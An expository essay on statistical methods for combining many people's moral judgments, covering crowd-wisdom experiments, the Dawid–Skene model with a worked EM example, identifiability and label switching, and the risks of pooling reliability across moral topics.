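Researchers have found shared biases of this sort in factual estimation. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) report in *Crowd control* that people tend to underestimate large quantities, and that showing them randomly chosen estimates from other people doesn't reduce the tendency. The method they test for correcting this relies on a known relationship between the true value and the size of the underestimate. People may also underrate harms that fall on very many victims. If so, averaging their ratings would preserve the mistake, and we have no set of correctly rated harms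 to derive a correction from.

### The choice of scale

Whether errors cancel also depends on the scale used for averaging. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including how many people live in Switzerland per square kilometre. The answer was 184, but the students' first guesses averaged 2,644 because a few were enormous. Over all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in only 21.3% of cases. Taking logarithms of the guesses before averaging, which amounts to using the geometric mean, raised this to 77.1%.

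Comparisons of harms probably have the same problem. If three judges say that one death is as bad as 10, 1,000 and 100,000 broken arms respectively, the mean is 33,670. If the same judges instead say what fraction of a death one broken arm is worth, they answer 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. The mean is then about 0.034, which makes one death as bad as roughly 30 broken arms. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, but the averages imply ratios that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

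The median and the geometric mean both give 1,000 whichever way we put the question. That is a good reason to prefer them here, but it isn't evidence that 1,000 is right. Lorenz and colleagues could defend using the geometric mean partly by showing that it came closer to the true answers.

### Judges who see one another's answers

People rarely form moral opinions alone, and three experiments on factual questions found different effects on the average when judges influenced one another.

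Lorenz and colleagues had students answer each question five times, in groups of 12, and paid them for accuracy. Between rounds, the students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. Where they saw others' answers, diversity fell sharply but the group's collective error didn't fall significantly, so by the identity the average student must have become more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

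Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a similar experiment online with groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a pictured meal or the number of candies in a jar, then revised their answers twice. In 13 decentralized groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. The error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with decreases in 12 of the 13 groups. In eight control groups, where people revised alone, it went from 0.69 to 0.68, a change that chance could easily explain.

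The improvement is modest and seems to come from how people revise their answers. Participants whose first answers were further from the truth changed them more, even after controlling for how far they were from their neighbours' answers, so the average moved towards the better-informed participants. Their advantage was knowledge of the particular question rather than general skill, since accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another.

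*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested whether discussion makes a crowd's estimates more accurate. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people each answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. These figures come from the 280 groups that returned complete answers, well under half of the total, but in a later laboratory experiment the average of four group answers also had less error than the average of the whole crowd.

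Answering a second time explains little of this improvement, because people improved by less than 3% on the questions they hadn't discussed. Discussion made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups. In the formula, this raises the correlation within groups, but averaging across separate groups avoids much of the error that correlation adds. The agreed answers were also less biased than the averages of the members' first guesses.

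In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts from 125 online groups and found that groups that broke a question into parts did better than groups that exchanged numerical estimates. To estimate the steps inside a tall monument, for instance, a group might compare it to a 20-storey building and guess the steps per floor. A follow-up experiment found that telling groups to work this way made them more accurate. Part of a moral comparison can be broken up in the same way. A group weighing two harms can estimate how many people each one affects and for how long, and discussion may well improve those estimates. But the group must also judge how much each kind of suffering matters, and its members have no better-known quantity to estimate that from.

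### What the experimenters already knew

In all these studies, the researchers could tell whether influence helped because they knew the correct answers. Becker and colleagues took theirs from nutrition labels, manufacturers' websites and independent counts. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately chose factual questions, noting that earlier research on group consensus often used topics such as abortion, which have no well-defined correct answer, and so couldn't show whether influence had made a group wiser. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group is right.

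Becker and colleagues also ran 13 groups in which everyone saw only the answer of one central person, while that person saw the average of everyone else's. When the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the opposite side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Overall, the estimates in these groups drew closer together, but someone who saw only the estimates would have needed the actual number of candies to tell whether the group's answer was improving.

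## How can a model estimate the right answers and each judge's reliability together?

A majority vote or a plain average gives every judge the same influence, but we could do better if we knew how reliable each judge was. Suppose a judge with a reliability of 0.9 calls breaking a certain promise wrong, and two judges with a reliability of 0.6 call it not wrong. With even starting odds and independent errors, the likelihood ratios give odds of 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, that breaking the promise is wrong. That is a probability of 0.8 for the answer the majority rejected.

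Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each verdict becomes a vote with a fixed weight:

weight of a judge with reliability *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, the judge at 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and each judge at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker judges to outvote the stronger one. A judge at 1/2 has a weight of zero, and a judge below 1/2 has a negative weight.

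*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and, soon afterwards, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) showed that no rule is more likely to give the right answer than the weighted vote. It always picks the answer that is more probable given the verdicts. The result requires the judges' errors to be independent and the two answers to be equally likely before anyone votes. If they aren't equally likely, we add the logarithm of their starting odds to the total.

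It also requires us to know the reliabilities, and errors in them matter most when they are close to 1. A judge's weight is 2.20 at a reliability of 0.9, 4.60 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. If a judge answered all ten trial questions correctly and we set their reliability to 1, they would overrule everyone else on every later question. The 1982 result doesn't cover estimated reliabilities, which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) treats as a separate problem.

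### The Dawid–Skene model

If we knew the right answers, we could score the judges, and if we knew the judges' scores, we could work out the most probable answers. The Dawid–Skene model estimates both together from the verdicts. It has two sets of unknown quantities:

- the *prevalence* π(*k*), which is the share of acts whose right answer is *k*
- a confusion matrix for each judge, whose entry θ(*j*, *k*, *v*) is the probability that judge *j* gives verdict *v* when the right answer is *k*

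Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of 3,689 dental X-rays. The confusion matrices showed that four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but worse at recognising decay, while the fifth was much better at recognising decay than healthy teeth.

The model also assumes conditional independence, so for any one answer the judges' probabilities multiply. Since nobody knows which answer is right, we add up the possibilities, weighted by prevalence. The probability of all the verdicts, known as the *likelihood*, is then

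product over acts of [ sum over answers *k* of π(*k*) × product over judges *j* of θ(*j*, *k*, the verdict *j* gave) ]

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the prevalence and confusion matrices that maximize this number. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer for each act.

Dawid and Skene applied the model to pre-surgery assessments of 45 patients. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each patient and rated the patient's health on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart, which made seven ratings per patient and 315 in all. The model has 63 free parameters to estimate from these ratings, twelve in each of the five confusion matrices and three for the prevalences.

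In a later fit to the same data, Pullin and colleagues estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in the first category, 41% in the second, 14% in the third and 8% in the fourth. They also estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that, when they erred, they were typically one category off. The model assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a category with near certainty. One of the remaining five had a 60% probability of being in the second category and 40% of being in the first.

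Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, used a similar method on ten anaesthetists and 200 patients in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980). They compared each anaesthetist with the consensus and placed them on a scale from optimism to pessimism. The scale shows how optimistic each anaesthetist is relative to the others, so if all ten were too optimistic, the middle of the scale would be too.

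### One round of the algorithm

Dawid and Skene found the most likely values with the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the answers and scoring the judges. We can apply it to the four acts and five judges from the opening example. Tom calls none of the acts wrong, and the table below shows which judges condemn which acts.

We start by using the share of judges who call an act wrong as a provisional probability that it is wrong. This gives 0.4 for eating meat, 0.2 for the white lie, 0.8 for keeping the change and 0.6 for reading the diary. These add up to 2, so we expect two of the four acts to be wrong, a prevalence of 0.5.

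In the **maximisation step**, we score the judges. Jane condemned meat, the change and the diary, which together count as 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8 wrong acts out of an expected 2, so we estimate that she condemns 90% of wrong acts. She cleared only the lie, which counts as 0.8 of an act that isn't wrong, out of an expected 2, so we estimate that she clears 40% of such acts. We score the other judges the same way.

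| Judge | Condemns wrong acts | Clears other acts | Likelihood ratio of "wrong" | Likelihood ratio of "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Rosa | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Eric | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Amir | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | (never used) | 1 |

**The expectation step updates the answers.** Everyone except Tom called keeping the change wrong. If it is wrong, the prevalence times the probability of these five verdicts is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.1296. If it isn't, the corresponding product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.0126. The probability that it is wrong is 0.1296/(0.1296 + 0.0126), or about 0.91.

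The new probabilities replace the vote shares, and the next round scores the judges again.

| Act | Judges who call it wrong | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | Jane, Rosa | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| White lie | Amir | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Keeping the change | Jane, Eric, Amir, Rosa | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reading the diary | Jane, Amir, Rosa | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

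The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, described the general method and showed that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". But the likelihood peak it climbs towards depends on the starting values, so different starting values can lead to different answers.

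### Why agreement earns weight

In this example, the algorithm ends up assigning a probability of 100% to eating meat being wrong, although three of the five judges said it wasn't. Its final answers all match Jane's and Rosa's verdicts, and it rates both women as infallible.

The two judges always agree, so their shared verdicts raise the provisional probabilities of the answers they chose. Those probabilities raise both judges' scores, and the higher scores then raise the probabilities further. In general, judges gain weight by agreeing with an emerging consensus that their own votes helped to form.

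This is reasonable if the assumptions hold, because people who agree a lot are probably tracking the right answer when their errors are independent. Without independence, the same reasoning can mislead. If we remove Rosa's column and rerun the algorithm from the start, it settles on Eric's verdicts and counts only keeping the change as wrong. So adding Rosa, who gives the same verdicts as Jane, changes the answers about meat and the diary. If Rosa had copied Jane, her verdicts would have added no information about either act, but the output would have changed just as much.

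Four acts are far too few to estimate the model's eleven unknown quantities in this example. A longer list of acts would give Jane and Rosa more chances to differ, or Eric and Amir more chances to agree. But it wouldn't help if Rosa copied every answer.

Tom, by contrast, gives the same verdict whatever the act, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his votes have no effect, whereas in a majority vote they would count against every charge. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues found the same thing in data from an online game in which players label phrases in a text. A self-confessed spammer had chosen one label almost every time, and the Dawid–Skene model made those labels harmless.

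### Priors and pooling

Maximum likelihood often gives estimates of exactly 0 or 1, like Tom's scores in the first round. But four verdicts can't show that someone will never condemn a wrong act. Bayesian versions of the model avoid such estimates by starting with a *prior*, a range of expectations about the judges.

The prior acts roughly like a set of imaginary past cases. The default of 60% in the software by Pullin and colleagues counts for about as much as eight such cases for each possible right answer. With this prior, Jane's first-round score on wrong acts would fall from 0.9 to about (1.8 + 4.8)/(2 + 8) = 0.66. If she had condemned 90 of 100 wrong acts, it would fall only to 0.88. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, suggests a more optimistic prior, equivalent to 83% for a yes-or-no question. When there are few moral questions, the choice of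 prior can affect the estimates more than the verdicts do.

Bayesian fitting also uses many plausible sets of confusion matrices, not just the best one, so its estimates of the answers reflect uncertainty about the judges. Pullin and colleagues reached the same broad conclusions with both methods on the anaesthetists' data, but the single best fit gave estimates closer to 0 and 1, which they regard as overconfident.

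Modellers must also decide how similar to assume the judges are. A *pooled* model gives every judge the same confusion matrix, while an unpooled one, like the original Dawid–Skene model, estimates a separate one for each judge. *Partial pooling* pulls each judge's estimates towards the group average. The pull is stronger for judges with few verdicts and weaker when the judges vary a lot. The model estimates this variation from the data.

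Paun and colleagues compared these approaches on two language tasks with reference answers. In one, ten people judged whether each of 800 sentences followed from another sentence. The other was the labelling game, which covers 5,892 phrases.

| Method | Sentence pairs: share correct | Labelling game: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Unpooled (Dawid–Skene) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
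| Partially pooled | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On two smaller data sets, the models did about equally well. Partial pooling did poorly on the game, probably because a handful of good players made most of the annotations, while a large number of other players were much weaker. An average over both groups describes neither, so pulling the estimates for good players towards it wastes information. A moral panel drawn from two communities might cause the same problem.

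On one of the smaller data sets, where nearly everyone was highly accurate, the unpooled model predicted held-out labels worse than the pooled model did, because the differences it estimated between people were mostly noise.

These comparisons needed reference answers, and Paun and colleagues warn that even experts disagree about many of them. Testing a model's predictions of held-out verdicts doesn't require reference answers, so it can also be used for moral judgments. But it measures how well a model predicts what people will say, and a model could do that very well by learning their shared prejudices.

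### Questions of unequal difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that all questions with the same right answer are equally hard. If Amir recognises 80% of wrong acts, then under the model he has an 80% chance of recognising that a murder is wrong, and the same chance for a subtle breach of confidence.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add features of the questions, borrowing from the statistics of school examinations. In their fullest model, the probability that a judge answers a question correctly is

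λ + (1 − λ) × S(δ(α − β))

Here α is the judge's ability, which can differ between acts that are wrong and acts that aren't, and β is the question's difficulty. The parameter δ is how sharply the question separates strong judges from weak ones, λ is the chance of guessing right, and S converts log-odds into a probability. If λ is 0 and δ is 1, difficulty divides the judge's odds of being right. For a judge with odds of 4 to 1, a question that divides them by 3 leaves a 57% chance of a correct verdict, and one that divides them by 8 leaves a 33% chance. The model can therefore represent questions that most people get wrong.

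Han and colleagues tested 18 versions of the model on two data sets. In the first, five dentists examined roughly 4,000 X-rays for decay. In the second, nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence followed from the other in about 3,000 pairs. The tests were *posterior predictive checks*, which use the fitted model to generate many artificial data sets and check whether the real one looks typical of them.

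On the dental data, the Dawid–Skene model reproduced how many X-rays each dentist marked as decayed (p = 0.46) but not how many dentists marked each X-ray (p < 0.001). The researchers judged that only three of the 18 versions passed, all of which included difficulty. The version that added only difficulty passed most clearly. The version with all the extra features had a p-value of 0.01 on the second check, the number of dentists marking each X-ray, which many statisticians would call a failure.

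On the sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many middling vote counts and too little agreement. Differences in difficulty between questions can explain this. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the other half. Five judges would all be right on 41% of questions. If judges were instead right 75% of the time on every question, which is the same average, all five would be right on only 24%.

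A model that fits the data better may give only slightly better answers. In the comparison by Paun and colleagues, a model with both judge effects and difficulty got 93% of the sentence pairs right, compared with 92% for the Dawid–Skene model. Han and colleagues mention whether an action is ethical as an example of a yes-or-no rating, but their tests concern teeth and sentences, so how well such models fit moral data has to be tested separately.

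### How false independence produces overconfidence

When questions differ in difficulty, judges' errors are also not conditionally independent, because several judges tend to get a hard question wrong together. Multiplying their likelihood ratios then overstates the evidence, as it does whenever errors share a cause.

The example with 95% and 55% shows how large the effect can be. Suppose five judges answer, the starting odds are even, and easy and hard questions are equally common whichever answer is right. The middle column is calculated as if every verdict were independent with a reliability of 0.75, and the last column takes the two kinds of question into account.

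| Verdicts ("wrong" to "not wrong") | Probability of "wrong" if we assume independence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| 4 to 1 | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| 3 to 2 | 75.0% | 56.4% |

In the second row, the independent model puts the risk of error below 4%, but the true risk is more than 21%. The one dissenting verdict is a sign that the question is hard, which makes the other four verdicts much weaker evidence. The independent model counts the dissent as one vote against but does not reduce the weight of the other four.

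Adding judges makes this kind of overconfidence worse. If the judges are equally reliable and the starting odds are even, the independent model's log-odds are proportional to the winning side's vote margin, which usually widens as judges are added. But if the judges all rely on one source, the evidence doesn't grow with the margin.

A difficulty term accounts for one cause that affects all the judges on a question, but not for causes that only some of them share. If Jane and Rosa belong to the same church and Eric does not, Jane's and Rosa's verdicts may still be correlated after we allow for how hard each act is to judge. We would then need to model which judges share which influences, and the verdicts alone may not show whether two people agree because of their church or because they are both right.

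The anaesthetists' data may have a milder version of this problem. The model treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings of each form as independent, given the patient's true category. But someone who misinterpreted a form in the first session could easily have made the same mistake a few weeks later. If that happened often, part of the near-certainty about 40 of the 45 patients came from counting one person's opinion three times.

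## When do the judgments point to only one solution?

The EM algorithm always returns an answer, but another answer might fit the verdicts just as well. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its unknown quantities uniquely. If two different sets of reliabilities would produce the same verdicts in the long run, asking more questions can't tell us which set is correct. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, treat identifiability as a question to settle before estimation. They ask whether knowing exactly how often each pattern of verdicts occurs would determine the unknowns.

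A rough check is to count unknowns and equations. On yes-or-no questions, the Dawid–Skene model has one unknown for the prevalence and two for each judge's confusion matrix, so two judges give five unknowns. Their verdicts can form four patterns, but the frequencies of the patterns add up to 1, so they give only three independent equations.

| Judges | Unknown quantities | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
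| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With two judges, there are too few equations to determine their reliabilities, even under simplifying assumptions. Suppose half the acts are wrong, and each judge errs equally often on right and wrong acts. Each judge then condemns half the acts whatever their reliability, so only how often the two agree is informative. If Jane and Eric agree on 74% of acts, their reliabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.74, or about 0.85 each.

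With three judges there are as many equations as unknowns, but having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, which we can restate with four judges who answer only "wrong" or "not wrong" about acts that are in fact forbidden, permitted or required. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but some of the unknowns can change together without changing any frequency, so infinitely many solutions fit.

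### Three judges and two solutions

For three judges who err equally often on both kinds of act, we can solve the problem by hand. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, and Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give equivalent solutions. Suppose Jane, Eric and Amir judge a very long list of acts, with conditionally independent errors and reliabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Jane and Eric agree when both are right or both are mistaken:

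agreement rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The algebra is simpler if we rescale both sides. Let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for an infallible judge, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always mistaken. Let *c* = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. Since *p* = (1 + *a*)/2, the agreement rate is

[(1 + *a*₁)(1 + *a*₂) + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)]/4 = (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2

and therefore *c*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. The same holds for the other two pairs. If we multiply the two *c*'s that involve Jane and divide by the one that doesn't, Eric's and Amir's *a*'s cancel:

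*a*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃/*c*₂₃

The share of acts that are wrong doesn't appear in the formula, because these judges agree equally often on both kinds of act.

| Pair | Agreement rate | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Jane and Eric | 74% | 0.48 |
| Jane and Amir | 66% | 0.32 |
| Eric and Amir | 62% | 0.24 |

With these rates, *a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *a*₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If *a*₁ is 0.8, then *a*₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and *a*₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, and the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If *a*₁ is −0.8, the other two are also negative, and the reliabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

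Both solutions match everything we could observe, not just the agreement rates. Suppose 30% of the acts are wrong and the judges have the higher reliabilities. All three then condemn an act with probability 0.3 × 0.504 + 0.7 × 0.006, or about 15.5%. If instead 70% of the acts are wrong and the judges have the lower reliabilities, the probability is 0.7 × 0.006 + 0.3 × 0.504, which is the same sum in a different order. Every other pattern of verdicts also has the same probability under both solutions. This is because the second solution swaps which acts are wrong and which are not, so each verdict that was correct under the first is mistaken under the second, and vice versa.

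*Label switching* means that a model with a hidden answer fits equally well if the answers swap names and every judge's error rates swap to match. There are *r*! ways to assign names to *r* possible answers, so a four-category moral scale has 24 equivalent solutions.

Allman and colleagues say that label switching doesn't prevent statisticians from using these models, and in many applications it is harmless. For example, biologists use them to sort bacteria into types based on yes-or-no traits, and it doesn't matter which type they call A. But when the two types are "wrong" and "not wrong", we need to know which is which.

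### Choosing between the two solutions

We can choose between the two solutions if we know that one judge beats chance. If Jane does, *a*₁ must be 0.8 rather than −0.8, and the other reliabilities follow. We don't need to know in advance that her reliability is 0.9, because we can calculate it from the agreement rates. The method also works if some judges are usually mistaken. If a fourth judge's *c* with each of the others were negative and Jane beat chance, the fourth judge would have to do worse than chance.

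Researchers make assumptions of different strengths to choose between the solutions. Bonald and Combes require that at least three judges do better or worse than chance and that the average reliability exceeds 1/2. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most judges are better than random. Han and colleagues exclude raters whose answers are systematically reversed, because otherwise their model has two peaks, one with cooperative raters and one with adversarial ones. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model for anthropologists who question informants about their culture. In this model, each informant either knows the answer or guesses, so nobody can do worse than chance.

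These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the agreement rates among five judges fit only two solutions. In the first, two judges have a reliability of 0.95 and three have 0.35. In the second, the same two have 0.05 and the other three have 0.65. Average reliability is 0.59 in the first and 0.41 in the second, so Bonald and Combes's assumption that the average exceeds 0.5 selects the first. The assumption that most judges beat chance selects the second. The verdicts favour neither assumption, and each may itself be a moral claim, since it concerns who tends to judge moral questions correctly.

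### More complicated judges and questions

Most people probably don't err equally often in both directions. For stern or lenient judges, agreement rates aren't enough. We also need to know how often each judge condemns an act and how often all three condemn the same one. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariances between pairs of judges together with a three-way version of the same quantity. Count "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, and let *d* be how much more often a judge condemns acts that are wrong than acts that aren't. If the prevalence is π, then

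covariance of judges 1 and 2 = π(1 − π)*d*₁*d*₂

three-way quantity = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃

If we square the three-way quantity and divide by the product of the three covariances, the judges' *d* values cancel, leaving (1 − 2π)²/[π(1 − π)]. A ratio of 2.25, for example, means that the prevalence is either 20% or 80%. After we choose one, the covariances give each judge's *d*, and each judge's overall rate of condemnation gives the two error rates. So there are still exactly two solutions when the three judges lean in different directions.

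A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal covers questions with more than two possible answers. Write each judge's confusion matrix with one row for each right answer. The judge's *Kruskal rank*, *I*, is the largest number such that, in any *I* of the rows, no row is a weighted combination of the others. A higher rank means that the judge responds to the various answers in more distinct ways. If there are *r* answers and each of them sometimes occurs, the solution for three judges is unique, apart from label switching, whenever

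*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2

On a yes-or-no question, the three judges' ranks must add up to 6. No judge's rank can exceed 2, so each of the three must respond differently to acts that are wrong and acts that aren't. Tom never condemns anything, so his two rows are identical, his rank is 1, and he can't be one of the three.

With four possible answers, the total must be at least 10, out of a maximum of 12. Suppose Amir treats "permitted" and "permitted but unkind" alike. Two of his rows are then identical, so his rank is 1. Even if both of his colleagues have the full rank of 4, the total is only 9, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

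Allman and colleagues extend Kruskal's theorem to larger panels by dividing the judges into three teams and treating each team's combined verdicts as one judge's verdict. They show that 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 yes-or-no judges are enough for *r* hidden answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three judges are enough for two answers, and five for three or four, so a fifth judge would solve the problem in Goodman's example.

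Their result is *generic*, which means that it has exceptions, but they take up zero volume in the space of possible panels, just as a line has no area. This is reassuring if we have unlimited data, but with limited data a panel close to an exception is nearly as hard to analyse as the exception itself. On a yes-or-no question, a panel of people who barely beat chance is close to an exception.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) combines tables of how often pairs of judges gave each combination of verdicts, which take less data to estimate than three-way frequencies. Its main condition for a unique solution is that for every possible answer, some judge gives that answer almost only when it is right. This judge may miss many cases. Someone who condemns only a third of wrong acts, but never condemns any others, meets the condition for "wrong".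 A different judge can meet it for "not wrong", and the analyst doesn't need to know who either of them is. Even then, the solution is unique only up to label switching.

Doctors or dentists with enough training could plausibly meet this condition. For a moral panel, it is a stronger assumption than that someone on the panel beats chance, because each answer needs at least one judge whose verdicts for it are nearly certain to be correct.

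### Many questions, answered by overlapping judges

The theorems assume unlimited data, but with real data we have to estimate the agreement rates. If Jane, Eric and Amir judged only 100 acts, each observed rate would typically be off by about five percentage points. Suppose Eric and Amir agreed on 57% of the acts instead of the expected 62%, while the other two rates were exactly as expected. The formula would then put Jane's reliability at 102%, which is impossible.

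The problem is worse when judges are weak. Two judges who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of acts, while two who guess at random agree on 50%. With 2,500 acts, the typical error in an agreement rate is one percentage point, half the difference we are trying to detect. In Bonald and Combes's guarantee for their method, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/*a*⁴ when the judges are about equally good. Replacing judges of reliability 0.9 with judges of reliability 0.6 reduces *a* from 0.8 to 0.2, so about 256 times as many questions are needed.

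Judges must also answer many of the same questions. In Bonald and Combes's model, each judge answers a random share of the questions, and the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of that share. If each judge answers a tenth of the list, two judges share only about a hundredth of it. Not every pair of judges needs to share questions, but enough pairs must. If one panel judges medical cases, another judges the treatment of animals, and nobody serves on both, each panel has its own pair of solutions. Knowing that a medical judge beats chance wouldn't help us choose a solution for the animal panel.

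### Can promises and abortion share one reliability?

Few people will answer thousands of questions about promise-keeping, so analysts are likely to pool questions from many areas of morality. The three-judge formula is valid for a pooled list only if each judge's reliability is the same throughout the list.

Suppose half the list concerns promises and half concerns abortion, and three equally reliable judges make independent errors on every question.

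| Questions | Each judge's true reliability | Agreement rate of each pair | Reliability inferred from the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 0.9 | 82% | 0.9 |
| Abortion | 0.3 | 58% | 0.7 |
| Pooled list | 0.6 on average | 70% | 0.82 |

The last column uses the solution in which the judges do better than chance. For the pooled list, the formula estimates their average accuracy at 0.82, but the true average is 0.6. The estimate is too high because the judges are usually wrong about abortion but agree about it as often as they would if they were right 70% of the time.

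If we analysed the two topics separately, each would have two solutions, making four combinations. Pooling them leaves only two, because it assumes that anyone who beats chance about promises also beats chance about abortion. The verdicts provide no evidence for that assumption.

Pooling also misleads when everyone beats chance but people have different strengths. Suppose Jane has a reliability of 0.9 on promises and 0.6 on abortion, Rosa has the reverse, and Eric has 0.8 on both. On the pooled list, the formula overestimates Eric's reliability at 0.875 and underestimates Jane's and Rosa's at 0.7 each, when their true average is 0.75. It overestimates Eric because he agrees with each specialist on 65% of the questions, while they agree with each other on only 58%.

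Romney and colleagues call constant reliability a strong assumption, but they report that their method works well in practice when the assumption is only roughly true. They also suggest a weaker assumption, that people who do better on one part of a questionnaire do better on the rest. They expect this to hold within a coherent domain such as tennis, where someone who knows the rules of serving probably also knows the scoring.

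Morality doesn't seem to be that kind of domain. Some abilities, such as imagining how another person will be affected, probably help with judging both promises and abortion. But a verdict on abortion usually also depends on a view about the moral status of a fetus, which has little to do with promises. Someone who is wrong about that status may be wrong on nearly every abortion question, however well they judge promises. So a judge probably shouldn't be given one figure for both topics.

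The natural alternative is to estimate a separate reliability for each topic. This leaves fewer questions for each estimate, and for each topic we need a separate reason to think that somebody beats chance. We also need boundaries between topics, and it isn't obvious whether questions about euthanasia belong with those about abortion or with those about medical consent.

### Testing independence with a fourth judge

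With three judges, the number of equations equals the number of unknowns, so none are left to test the assumptions. A fourth judge provides a test. Each *c* should be the product of two judges' *a*'s, so if we divide the four judges into two pairs and multiply the two *c*'s, we should always get *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄:

*c*₁₂*c*₃₄ = *c*₁₃*c*₂₄ = *c*₁₄*c*₂₃

These equalities hold exactly when every trio that includes Jane gives the same estimate of her reliability.

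Suppose Rosa joins Jane, Eric and Amir with a reliability of 0.8. If her errors are independent of theirs, she agrees with Jane on 74% of acts, with Eric on 68% and with Amir on 62%, and all three products equal 0.1152. If Rosa and Jane have learned some of the same mistakes and agree on 84% of acts, the product that combines the Jane and Rosa pair with the Eric and Amir pair rises to 0.1632, while the other two stay the same. This shows that errors are dependent in one of those two pairs, but not which one. A fifth judge could show which, because a group of four has unequal products only if it contains both members of the dependent pair.

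Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turned these equalities into a method for finding groups of judges with related errors. For each pair of judges, they add up the differences between the products that should be equal, over all choices of two other judges. A large total suggests that the pair's errors have a common source. They applied the method to a competition to detect DNA mutations, with more than 100 algorithms and over 100,000 cases. The correct answers to one data set were public, and the dependencies they found there were similar to the actual ones. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) describes the same approach for algorithms that look for unusual particle collisions.

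If a panel fails the test, we can't drop the independence assumption and still solve for every unknown. Platanios and colleagues show that, without that assumption, the unknown error rates always outnumber the equations from agreement rates by the number of judges. They therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. On two data sets with known answers, the estimated error rates were within a few percentage points of the true ones. This supports the choice for the algorithms tested, but not necessarily for moral judges.

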